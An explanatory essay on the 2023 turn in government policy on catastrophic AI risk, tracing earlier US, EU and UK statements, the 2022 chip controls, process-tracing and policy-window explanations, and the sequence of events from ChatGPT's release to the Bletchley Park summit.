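# What the 2023 policy turn reveals about why governments had ignored catastrophic AI risk

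## The 2023 turn and what a sudden change can prove

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People might misuse an AI system, for instance to design a disease, or a system might act against its makers' intentions in ways they could not correct. Extinction risk, which philosophers also call existential risk, is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. People who fear a loss of control are usually thinking of something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do.

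The idea that AI could be catastrophic had well-known backers long before governments took it up. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), notes that in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Governments and parliaments mostly went on discussing economic growth, biased algorithms and privacy. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, did consider superintelligent machines in 2018, and judged many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It is fair to say that governments neglected the risk, because they knew of it and gave it little attention, money or staff.

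On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public. Users typed questions or instructions in ordinary language, and it replied in fluent prose, drafted letters or wrote computer code. It had a million users within five days, according to the World Economic Forum's *The AI Governance Summit* (2023), and about 100 million a month by early 2023. Earlier AI products had mostly done one job, such as recommending videos or playing chess, but ChatGPT handled a wide range of tasks and gave many people their first direct experience of an advanced AI model.

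The 2023 turn is the change in what governments said and did about AI between about April and November 2023. In March the British government wrote in a white paper on AI regulation that specific rules for the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT would be "premature". By early November it had hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of "frontier AI", the new official label for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and both the United States and China had signed the summit's declaration. Britain had also founded an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. President Joe Biden had ordered American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had issued a joint statement on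 AI on 30 October. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Redefining AI governance* (2023) records the dates of both the statement and the summit.

### Seven explanations of the neglect

People have offered very different reasons why governments had left the subject alone for so long.

- Before ChatGPT, no AI system that a minister could try in person showed abilities that made a catastrophe look possible.
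- Leading researchers dismissed the danger as remote or confused, and officials deferred to them.
- Politicians and civil servants feared ridicule, because talk of machines wiping out humanity sounded like science fiction.
- Technology companies lobbied against rules that would have cost them money.
- Voters were indifferent, so the issue had little salience (prominence in people's minds, as distinct from the answers they give when a pollster asks) and no politician stood to gain from it.
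- Advocates who worried about catastrophe were absent from the places where governments make policy, or advocates of other AI issues crowded them out.
- Governments had no usable tools for reducing the risk and no ministry responsible for doing so.

The written record from before 2023 fits several of these explanations equally well. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020, and found the warnings of figures such as Hawking and Elon Musk "hardly present". Officials would have left these warnings out whether they had seen no dangerous system, feared looking foolish, or worked for an agency with no power to act. Because a decade of silence gives little means of choosing between these explanations, the moment it ended is more informative than another year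 of it would have been.

### What follows from a change, and what does not

Suppose, for illustration, that voters thought about AI as rarely in November 2023 as they had two years before. Their indifference could not by itself explain why governments behaved differently at the two dates, because it was present at both. Nor could it have been enough on its own to keep governments idle, because in 2023 they acted despite it. It might still have helped to sustain the neglect. A forest that has been dry since June and catches fire in August burns partly because it is dry, but the dryness doesn't explain why the fire started on that particular day. To learn whether frightened voters would have brought action sooner, an investigator would have to find a country or period in which voters were frightened.

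Slow growth complicates this rule. The AI safety policy community may have grown year by year with no jump in 2023. Steady growth cannot explain why the turn came in 2023, but it can determine how many trained people and finished proposals were available when it did. Anyone who rules out a factor because it "did not change" therefore has to look at the whole preceding decade, not only the months around ChatGPT's release.

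A harder problem is that several of the suspected causes changed at almost the same time. By the end of May 2023, the public had been using ChatGPT for six months. Senior researchers had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three leading AI developers, had signed it too. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in the same month they also met the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed how severe the existential risk was. The visible evidence, expert opinion, the respectability of the topic and the companies' public position had therefore all changed, and the dates are compatible with any one of these changes, or any combination of them, having mattered.

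Other kinds of evidence can reduce the number of possible explanations. The order of events within those months can rule some out, since a minister who shifted before the researchers' statement came out cannot have been responding to it. Memoranda and speeches from the time sometimes give officials' reasons. Comparing countries can also help. If two governments faced the same chatbot but only one had eminent scientists at home raising the alarm, a difference in their behaviour is some evidence of the scientists' influence. Finally, some of the factors may have weakened again after 2023, which would provide a second change to compare with the first.

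Comparison between countries also counts against purely local causes. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, identifies the first international initiatives on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the British summit, all of which followed ChatGPT. Sunak's interest in technology can explain much of what Britain did, but it can hardly explain what the G7 did unless the other governments were copying London. Because governments may copy one another, ten governments acting at once do not provide ten separate tests of an explanation.

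The factors may also have acted in sequence. If ChatGPT led researchers to speak out, and the researchers then persuaded ministers, both caused the turn, and it makes little sense to ask which one did. Explaining the earlier neglect requires knowing whether the same researchers, saying the same things, would have persuaded ministers in 2019, when there was no chatbot to point to. If they would have, what had been lacking was the researchers' willingness to speak; otherwise, it was the evidence.

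Whatever ended the neglect was not necessarily the thing whose absence had caused it. An alarm clock wakes people who were asleep because they were tired. Similarly, a shock as large as ChatGPT could have pushed governments past an obstacle that had nothing to do with a lack of evidence, such as the fear of ridicule. If that obstacle survived the shock, it would begin to hold governments back again as the shock wore off, and the neglect would return without any change in the evidence.

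In 2023 the British government gave speeches, hosted a summit and founded an institute, but it declined to pass a law on the development of frontier models. Company lobbying would mainly explain the missing law, because a company has less to lose from a summit than from a binding duty. The British turn is therefore a strong test of the claim that lobbyists kept the subject out of official discussion, but only a weak test of whether they prevented binding rules.

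### Weighing two explanations against each other

Political scientists use the term process tracing for the attempt to establish the cause of a single case by setting rival explanations against the evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give step-by-step guidelines for doing this with probabilities. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far new evidence should move a belief. For two explanations, A and B, it takes this form:

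odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let A be the explanation that governments neglected catastrophic risk because they lacked usable tools, and B the explanation that they had seen no evidence of capability. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, so the odds of A to B are 1 to 1. A government then founds a body to test AI models when nobody has an agreed method of testing them. That would be odd if a lack of tools had been holding it back, so give the event a probability of 20% under A. It is much more likely under B, since the evidence has just arrived and the government is in a hurry, so give it 60%. The new odds are 1/1 × 20/60, or 1 to 3, which means A has fallen from 50% to 25% and B has risen from 50% to 75%.

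Next, suppose officials later recall that the technology moved faster than they had expected. Both explanations make this recollection likely, say 70% under each. The ratio is 70/70, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3. The recollection may be sincere and true, but it is not evidence for one explanation over the other. The same would hold if both explanations had given it a probability of 5%, although it would then have been a great surprise.

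Suppose a historian also finds a minister's request from 2019 for measures against catastrophic AI risk, and a reply from civil servants that they had none to offer. If such an exchange is 60% likely under A and only 15% likely under B, it multiplies the odds of A by 4, from 1:3 to 4:3, so A is now slightly ahead at about 57%. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the historian judges how likely each new item is given the items already counted. For example, ten newspapers that repeat one minister's remark provide roughly as much evidence as one newspaper.

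Fairfield and Charman insist that an investigator state the rival explanations. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove proves a lot if the only other suspect is a total stranger, but little if it is a bitter former spouse who had access to A's belongings and could have planted it. Similarly, the Sunak government's change of course after the researchers' statement in 2023 is fairly strong evidence that experts influenced policy if the alternative is that nothing outside government had changed, but weak evidence if the alternative is that ministers were responding to a chatbot with 100 million users.

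A historian cannot measure the probability that a government would found an institute under a given hypothesis, and Fairfield and Charman accept that any figure involves a good deal of arbitrariness. They find the procedure useful partly for locating disagreement, because two scholars who reach opposite conclusions can find out which piece of evidence they read differently. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, later defended the approach against critics who doubted that researchers could carry it out or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The reasoning works without exact figures, as long as an investigator can say that an event was much more likely under one explanation than under another.

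A more serious difficulty here is that the explanations overlap. Fairfield and Charman prefer rival hypotheses that exclude one another, and they suggest rewriting mixed causes as separate hypotheses. For a case with two possible motives, they list five hypotheses, ranging from predominantly one motive, through an equal mixture, to predominantly the other. Doing the same for seven overlapping explanations would produce a list too long to use.

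### Kingdon's policy windows

The main scholarly alternative to a single-cause explanation is a structured account of how several causes combine. The American political scientist John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects come to occupy the US federal government. He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations from 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which a government notices a problem, looks for remedies and picks the best.

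Kingdon described three parallel streams, which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises. In the problem stream, attention moves from one problem to another, often after a "focusing event" such as a disaster. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups work on proposals, which usually need years of revision before they look affordable, workable and acceptable. The politics stream includes shifts in the national mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of government, which can make those in power receptive. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, during a short period Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes policy entrepreneurs as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing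 the agenda. They help to join the streams by attaching a solution they already favour to a problem that has just become prominent.

The seven explanations of the neglect fit this scheme. Missing evidence, dismissive experts and the fear of ridicule belong mostly to the problem stream, the lack of tools to the policy stream, and lobbying and indifferent voters to the politics stream. A lack of advocates would be a lack of policy entrepreneurs. If Kingdon is right, each gap could have been enough to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda, and filling all but one would have produced no visible result. The last factor to change would then look like the sole cause, although it was only the last of several conditions to be met.

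Kingdon observed that a dramatic event seldom holds attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". If so, the unheeded warnings of the previous decade contributed to the 2023 turn. He also observed that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, which Cairney and Zahariadis call partly counter-intuitive. On that view, the lack of a solution both prevents action and discourages people in government from looking at the problem at all.

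Some details of the British case seem to fit Kingdon's account closely. The Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that London host a global summit on AI ethics, and the idea came back in 2023 as a summit on safety. Sunak's government first announced its £100 million AI taskforce as a way to secure British capabilities and spread the use of reliable models, then redirected it towards safety, and it later became the safety institute. In both cases the government used a solution devised for one purpose to serve another. Sunak had also taken office only weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so a change of leader coincided with the new problem. But Biden acted too, though he was not a new president, which suggests that a change of leader was at most a help.

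Writers on AI policy have applied the idea to the turn and reached different conclusions. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, says organisations concerned with frontier AI saw a window open with ChatGPT and worked hard to use it, and concludes that it was probably "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also use Kingdon's framework and treat the launch as a focusing event, but argue that it sped up the concentration of power in the largest technology companies. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, emphasises ideas, arguing that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity.

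The same framework can accommodate both safety campaigners and technology giants as the people who benefited from the window, which points to its weakness. DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that scholars who use Kingdon's vocabulary do not share definitions of its terms, and "focusing event" is one example. An established definition, which Schiff cites and then deliberately loosens for his own study, covers sudden and uncommon events that are typically harmful and confined to a particular place. ChatGPT's launch was sudden, but it does not meet this definition because it caused no deaths and the product was popular and available across much of the world. If the definition is loosened enough to include it, almost any well-publicised novelty qualifies. The framework then fits every change after the fact, and so has the same problem as the officials' recollection in the numerical example.

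The account is testable because it rules out a lasting change made without a prepared proposal. A new institution that officials invented from scratch in the summer of 2023 would count against it. The account also implies that attention should fall once the window closes, even while the technology keeps improving. If governments had neglected the risk only because evidence was missing, they should instead grow more attentive with each more capable model.

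## What governments had said and done before 2023

The claim that governments "ignored" catastrophic AI risk before 2023 can mean at least four things, and each should leave a different written record. Officials who were unaware of the risk would have written nothing about it. Those who dismissed the argument as unrealistic would have explained why. Those who accepted that the danger could matter one day but deferred it, perhaps asking someone to keep watch, would have named a time or condition for returning to it. Others may have taken measures that were relevant to the danger while giving a different reason for them. This last case is the hardest to recognise, because the record would show the action but not the motive.

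A government can also mention a danger without intending to act on it, so it matters whether each document came with money, staff or a legal duty.

### Washington's case for waiting

The most carefully argued official statement of the period came from the White House in October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, describes how AI systems might design successively better ones until machines far surpassed human intelligence. It says this could end with "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concludes that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

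These officials must have been aware of the risk. The White House had asked the public for comments on AI that June and had published 161 responses in September. Some came from people worried about superintelligent machines, who read the resulting report closely. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American research group devoted to the problem, reproduced the passage within days.

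The council gave two reasons for its judgment. One was that "General AI", which it defined as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was "at least decades" away. The council called this the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it. It also pointed to a long history of over-optimism: the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. But the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of human-level General AI by 2040 at 50% or more. That is consistent with "at least decades", since 2040 was 24 years away. Still, an even chance of developing a technology that might conceivably end humanity within one working lifetime is not an obvious reason to leave policy alone.

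The council's other reason, meant to remove that worry, was that a government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, officials do not need to decide whether superintelligence is coming.

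The council made this claim without listing what a government would do if the fears were justified, so a reader cannot compare the two lists. Some of the measures of 2023 suggest that they differ. President Biden's reporting order, for instance, would be an odd response to faulty drones or leaked medical records. It makes sense mainly for someone who thinks the next system might be dangerous in a new way.

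The council recommended deferring action while watching for warning signs. A subcommittee drawn from about twenty departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, was to monitor the field and report regularly to senior officials, "especially with regard to milestones". The government was to watch for the same milestones abroad, and companies were to keep it informed of their progress, including how likely they were to reach a milestone soon.

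Researchers had told the White House what such milestones might look like. Some expected a single system to take on an ever wider range of loosely defined tasks, and the council's example was a robot that could do all the housework. Others expected one method to replace several separate ones. Others pointed to specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned on one task to another. The council imagined a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. The language models of the early 2020s came close to that description. The council's plan therefore had a fair chance of alerting the government, provided that someone was still watching for the milestones. Obama left office three months later, and the council's recommendations did not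 bind his successor.

### A sentence that the European Parliament removed

In Brussels the subject got further into an official text, though part of it was later removed. The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. In 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee began preparing such a request on robots, led by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. Her draft of 31 May, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), stated that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It added that if people did not prepare for this, it could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

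That is a plain statement of extinction risk, in a draft by an elected legislator, seven years before the Bletchley Park summit. The statement was later dropped. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)*, an entry in a public database of the Parliament's work, lists an amendment to delete all of it, submitted by Kallas, then an Estonian member and later her country's prime minister. Delvaux seems to have wanted only to soften the timing. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment under her name that replaces "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" but keeps the reference to the survival of the species.

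The committee's version of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), reads like a compromise between the two. On this point, it says only that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". The full Parliament adopted the same words on 16 February.

The amendments include no explanation. Kallas also proposed deleting the draft's opening reference to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which suggests some impatience with science fiction, and elsewhere she added a warning against stifling innovation. Fear of ridicule, concern for industry, or a belief that the claim was false would each explain what she did. Members kept the reference to Frankenstein but dropped the one to the survival of the species, so distaste for fantasy can hardly be the full explanation.

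The Parliament's requests became stronger in some respects, however, so the change was not simply a retreat. Delvaux's draft had called on the Commission for research programmes with "short-term verification" of results. The adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". It also stated that human control over intelligent machines "at all times" was essential, a requirement missing from the draft's general principles. Members gave up the most alarming description of the danger but adopted two requests that someone worried about it might well have made. The overall effect was to defer the issue and call for research in the meantime.

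The draft had also called for a European agency for robotics and AI with its own budget and expert staff. Kallas proposed deleting that too. The proposal survived, but the call to create the agency became a request that the Commission "consider" creating it. In June 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, the Commission launched a High-Level Expert Group on AI to look at economic benefits, data protection, digital rights and ethics.

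European legislators discussed extinction in front of a whole committee and decided to leave it out of the final resolution. A historian who had only that resolution would wrongly conclude that they had never discussed it. The absence of a risk from a finished document is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote it were unaware of the risk. This limits what can be learned by counting mentions of catastrophic risk in published documents, as Schiff did for the United States.

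### London: mundane risks, and terminators at the United Nations

British politicians came closest to dismissing the risk outright. In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee found many hopes and fears about AI exaggerated. Its members had discussed the prospect of "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". By this they meant prejudice built into automated decisions, the power of companies that hold vast amounts of data, and systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. They also thought AI-specific rules were "not appropriate at this stage".

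The committee was less dismissive of misuse. It cited a warning from 26 academic and industry experts about malicious uses of AI. It recommended that funders of AI research require applicants to show that they understood how others might misuse the results, and it asked the government to consider AI in its next cyber security strategy. The harms it had in mind were mostly fraud and sabotage, far short of mass death, but later worries about AI and biological weapons rest on the same reasoning.

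The committee proposed a global summit, an idea the Sunak government later revived, where governments would agree on "international norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment" of AI. The proposal did not concern superintelligence, and the committee's members saw the summit partly as a way for Britain to lead.

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (June 2018) described AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges" for the economy. It announced or confirmed three new bodies: an Office for AI, an AI Council with members from industry, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The first big project was to use AI against chronic disease by 2030. When the committee raised sensationalist reporting and the need to explain risks, ministers answered that they were working towards "a more constructive narrative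 around AI". So by 2018 the British government had committed money and staff to AI, to support growth, health and the handling of data.

In September 2019 Boris Johnson, two months into his term as British prime minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the elderly or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues treat the speech as a return to the most extreme risks, but note that it led to no immediate action. It is hard to say whether Johnson was worried or merely entertaining his audience. The speech shows that he had heard of the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and that a prime minister could mention it in public, at least through a film reference.

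Britain's National AI Strategy followed in 2021. It was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", and it dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a section at the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic dangers. The government had acknowledged the danger but put off the work.

In its next document, in July 2022, the government went the other way and asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". Most officials probably regarded a loss of human control as hypothetical, and would have taken this as an instruction to leave it alone. The preference for light rules lasted past the release of ChatGPT four months later and into the white paper of March 2023. Because British policy had moved a little closer to the subject in 2021 and away again in 2022, the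 speed of the turn in 2023 is harder to explain as the last step of a gradual process.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. Unlike the texts above, these controls imposed legal duties on some of the world's largest companies, and the Commerce Department had to enforce them. They also directly affected the development of powerful AI, because developers need vast numbers of such chips to train their best models. If any government acted on catastrophic AI risk under another name before 2023, it was most likely through these controls.

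The idea of controlling chips had been around for some time. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In 2021 the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Ritchie and colleagues, it favoured caution about regulation at home and discussed export controls to keep technology with military uses from China and other adversaries. Its members worried about losing a race with China but, in that account, showed little concern that the race itself might end badly for everyone.

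The officials who designed the controls expected more from AI than the public did. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan, a former White House adviser, described a handful of people who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was the key to AI. Two developments in 2020 had convinced them. Researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, had shown that language models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. OpenAI had then released GPT-3, which was much larger than its predecessors and seemed to confirm the pattern.

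The administration publicly justified the controls by what the chips could do for nuclear weapons and for making and breaking codes. Buchanan considers that justification entirely true, and he thinks the controls made sense whether or not anyone ever built powerful AI. White House officials had reasoned similarly in 2016, arguing that the right policy was the same under either view of the future. They concluded that the government could wait, whereas Buchanan's colleagues used the argument to persuade people who did not share their expectations to act at once.

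Buchanan gave this account three years after the event, when his predictions had come true and he had good reason to present them as foresight. But he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power, so his belief in the importance of computing power predates both the policy and the boom. The beliefs of the other officials who approved the controls are less clear, and many of them may have been thinking only about weapons.

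More importantly, an official can expect AI to become very powerful without expecting it to cause a catastrophe. Buchanan described the aim as a lead over China in a technology that would matter for national security, and in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, spoke publicly of keeping as large a lead as possible. Officials could pursue either aim without believing that AI might escape its makers' control.

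The controls still arguably count as action on catastrophic risk. They reduced the number of places where someone could build the most capable systems, which anyone who feared misuse by a hostile state would welcome. Buchanan also said that the lead in computing power "buys us time", and people worried about losing control of AI usually ask for more time. But the controls did not slow American companies or make them test their models, and someone who feared an uncontrollable system would have had as much reason to worry about one built in California as one built abroad. A policy designed to keep one country ahead may also encourage its companies to hurry.

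On balance, the controls are a clear case of action on powerful AI under another name. They are at most a partial case of action on catastrophic AI risk, because they covered only misuse by a rival state. A small group of officials used existing law to act on the future of AI before the public could see it, based on a research paper and a model that few voters had heard of. This undermines the common assumption that governments could not act that early.

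### Money, staff and duties

Apart from the chip controls, none of the American, British and European texts described here required anyone to act on catastrophic AI risk. Most could not have, since they were advisory reports, a resolution, a speech and a strategy. More importantly, there is little record of anything following from them.

The closest thing to a staff for catastrophic AI risk was the American subcommittee, whose members already worked for their own agencies and had many other AI matters to follow. Federal spending on AI research, which the National Science and Technology Council put at about $1.1 billion for 2015, was the closest thing to funding. That sum covered unclassified AI research of every kind, and the council argued for raising it because research would help economic growth and companies were reluctant to pay for basic science. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council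 of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. The proposed European agency would have had a budget and experts, but the Commission did not create it.

The British government set up a centre for data ethics in 2018 and proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019. Officials could give a new technological problem its own institution within a year or two of deciding that it was real, but they wrote only a paragraph about catastrophic AI risk.

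Several measures of 2023 had weaker forerunners in these texts. In 2016 the White House wanted companies to tell it voluntarily when they were approaching AI milestones, and in 2023 Biden ordered them to report. The Lords suggested a summit, and the European Parliament suggested a public body with technical expertise in AI. This is some evidence against the view that nobody had any idea what a government might do, but it is weaker than it looks, because a body that oversees self-driving vehicles would not have known how to find a dangerous ability in a language model.

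The word "ignored" is wrong if it means that governments had not heard of the risk. By 2019, people with official positions in Washington, Brussels and London had described it in writing or in public, some of them very precisely. Outright dismissal describes the Lords' view of superintelligence and the British instructions of July 2022, but not the White House report, in which officials conceded that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility. The record best fits deferral, in which officials accepted that the risk might one day become serious but gave almost nobody the job of noticing when it had.

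Ignorance of the argument therefore cannot explain the neglect. The White House officials argued for waiting largely because they believed General AI was decades away. New evidence could have shortened that estimate, which should have led them to reconsider. The European legislators' decision is harder to explain by a belief that the technology was distant. The sentence they were considering mentioned the survival of the species and gave a timescale of "a few decades". They removed both but kept the prediction that machines might outthink people.

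## The order of events from ChatGPT to Bletchley

Governments had put off the question of catastrophic AI risk for years, then took it up within about six months, so a few days between two events can matter. In the British case, much depends on a six-day gap in May 2023. The table lists the main warnings, product releases and government decisions in order.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public. |
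| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. |
| 22 March | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
| 29 March | The British government publishes its white paper, which leaves AI to existing regulators. |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on large general-purpose models. |
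| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has left Google and is warning about the technology. |
| 4 May | US Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the most powerful models. |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. |
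| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. |
| 12 June | Sunak tells a London technology conference that the three companies will give Britain early access to their models. |
| 18 July | The United Nations Security Council holds its first session on AI, with Britain in the chair. |
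| 21 July | Seven American companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including safety tests before release. |
| 19 September | Britain confirms that it has invited China to the summit. |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI safety institute. |
| 30 October | President Biden signs his executive order on AI, and the G7 leaders issue their statement. |
| 1–2 November | Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park. |

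The thinking behind a document is often older than its publication date suggests. The white paper came out fifteen days after GPT-4, but civil servants take months to draft such a text and agree it with other ministries. Its description of specific rules for general-purpose models as "premature" probably reflects a view formed before GPT-4's release. The white paper is therefore better evidence of the British position before GPT-4 than of the reaction to it. The same caution applies to Biden's order, which the White House had said in July that it was preparing.

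### The Downing Street meeting

On Wednesday 24 May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak at 10 Downing Street. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) describes students picketing a talk Altman gave at University College London that week.

Sunak and his visitors issued a joint statement the same day, which the British government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also defended the white paper as an "agile response", and the chief executives agreed to work closely with the new taskforce. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this the first time that the Prime Minister had publicly acknowledged a potential existential threat from "superintelligent"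 AI. That reading is somewhat generous, because the joint statement doesn't mention superintelligence and puts "existential threats" at the end of a list of topics. But no British prime minister had previously endorsed such a phrase in an official text about AI policy.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (January 2025) gives a fuller account. After a polite conversation about the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the November summit and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce examine new models before release.

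The declaration is clearly the extinction statement, which makes that comparison and which all three men signed, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirms. But the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting.

Sunak, or someone briefing him, may have seen the text early. The organisers had hundreds of signatures on the day of release, so they must have circulated the sentence beforehand, and the three chief executives may well have signed before they reached London. An official preparing the Prime Minister for such a meeting would have wanted to know about it. If so, the warning reached the British government before it reached the public, and could have influenced Sunak even though it was released six days after the meeting. Press coverage would then have played no part in what he said that day. His visitors' willingness to sign would have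 mattered at least as much as the scientists' eminence, because that was what he asked about.

TIME's sources could also have had a different letter in mind, most obviously the pause letter of March, but this fits badly because none of the three chief executives had signed it, so Sunak had no reason to ask them why they had. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the pause letter's warning of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". The sources would have had to confuse the document, its signatories and its best-known comparison. If they did, Sunak was responding to a campaign that had begun two months before the extinction statement, which only reinforced a worry he already had.

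The remaining possibility is that someone misremembered events from several weeks as happening at one meeting. The article appeared twenty months after the meeting, and the declaration isn't the only thing in TIME's account that entered the public record later. The government announced the summit on 7 June and the companies' offer of access on 12 June, and the joint statement of 24 May mentions neither. Someone who took part in several conversations that summer could easily have remembered a later question as part of the most memorable one. However, officials often keep an agreement quiet until they have settled its wording, and TIME reports that they did negotiate the wording of the access deal with the companies. The omissions from the joint statement are therefore weak evidence of a faulty memory. If the memory is nonetheless faulty, the extinction statement did not influence Sunak's language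 on 24 May, though it could still have affected what he did over the next two weeks.

It is hard to tell early sight of the text from a compressed memory, because a source would describe the meeting in much the same way in either case. The briefing papers that officials gave Sunak for the meeting could settle the matter if the government released them. Even without them, the joint statement shows that the phrase "existential threats" was in an official British text six days before the extinction statement was published. The extinction statement's publication and the headlines that followed therefore cannot have caused the first official acknowledgement, though earlier warnings, GPT-4 or conversations with the companies could have.

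The evidence is different for the later steps. After 30 May, Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. On 12 June he told his London audience that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". By then he was publicly giving the experts' warning as his reason, which is some evidence that it was his real reason.

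According to TIME, officials in Downing Street had not worked out what the "early or priority access" he announced meant. They asked the companies for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone holding them run a copy. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they saw they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

### Who came to Bletchley and what they agreed

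Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal preparations in early September. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Prime Minister's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, conducted the talks with other countries and companies. Clifford, a technology investor, later said he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks.

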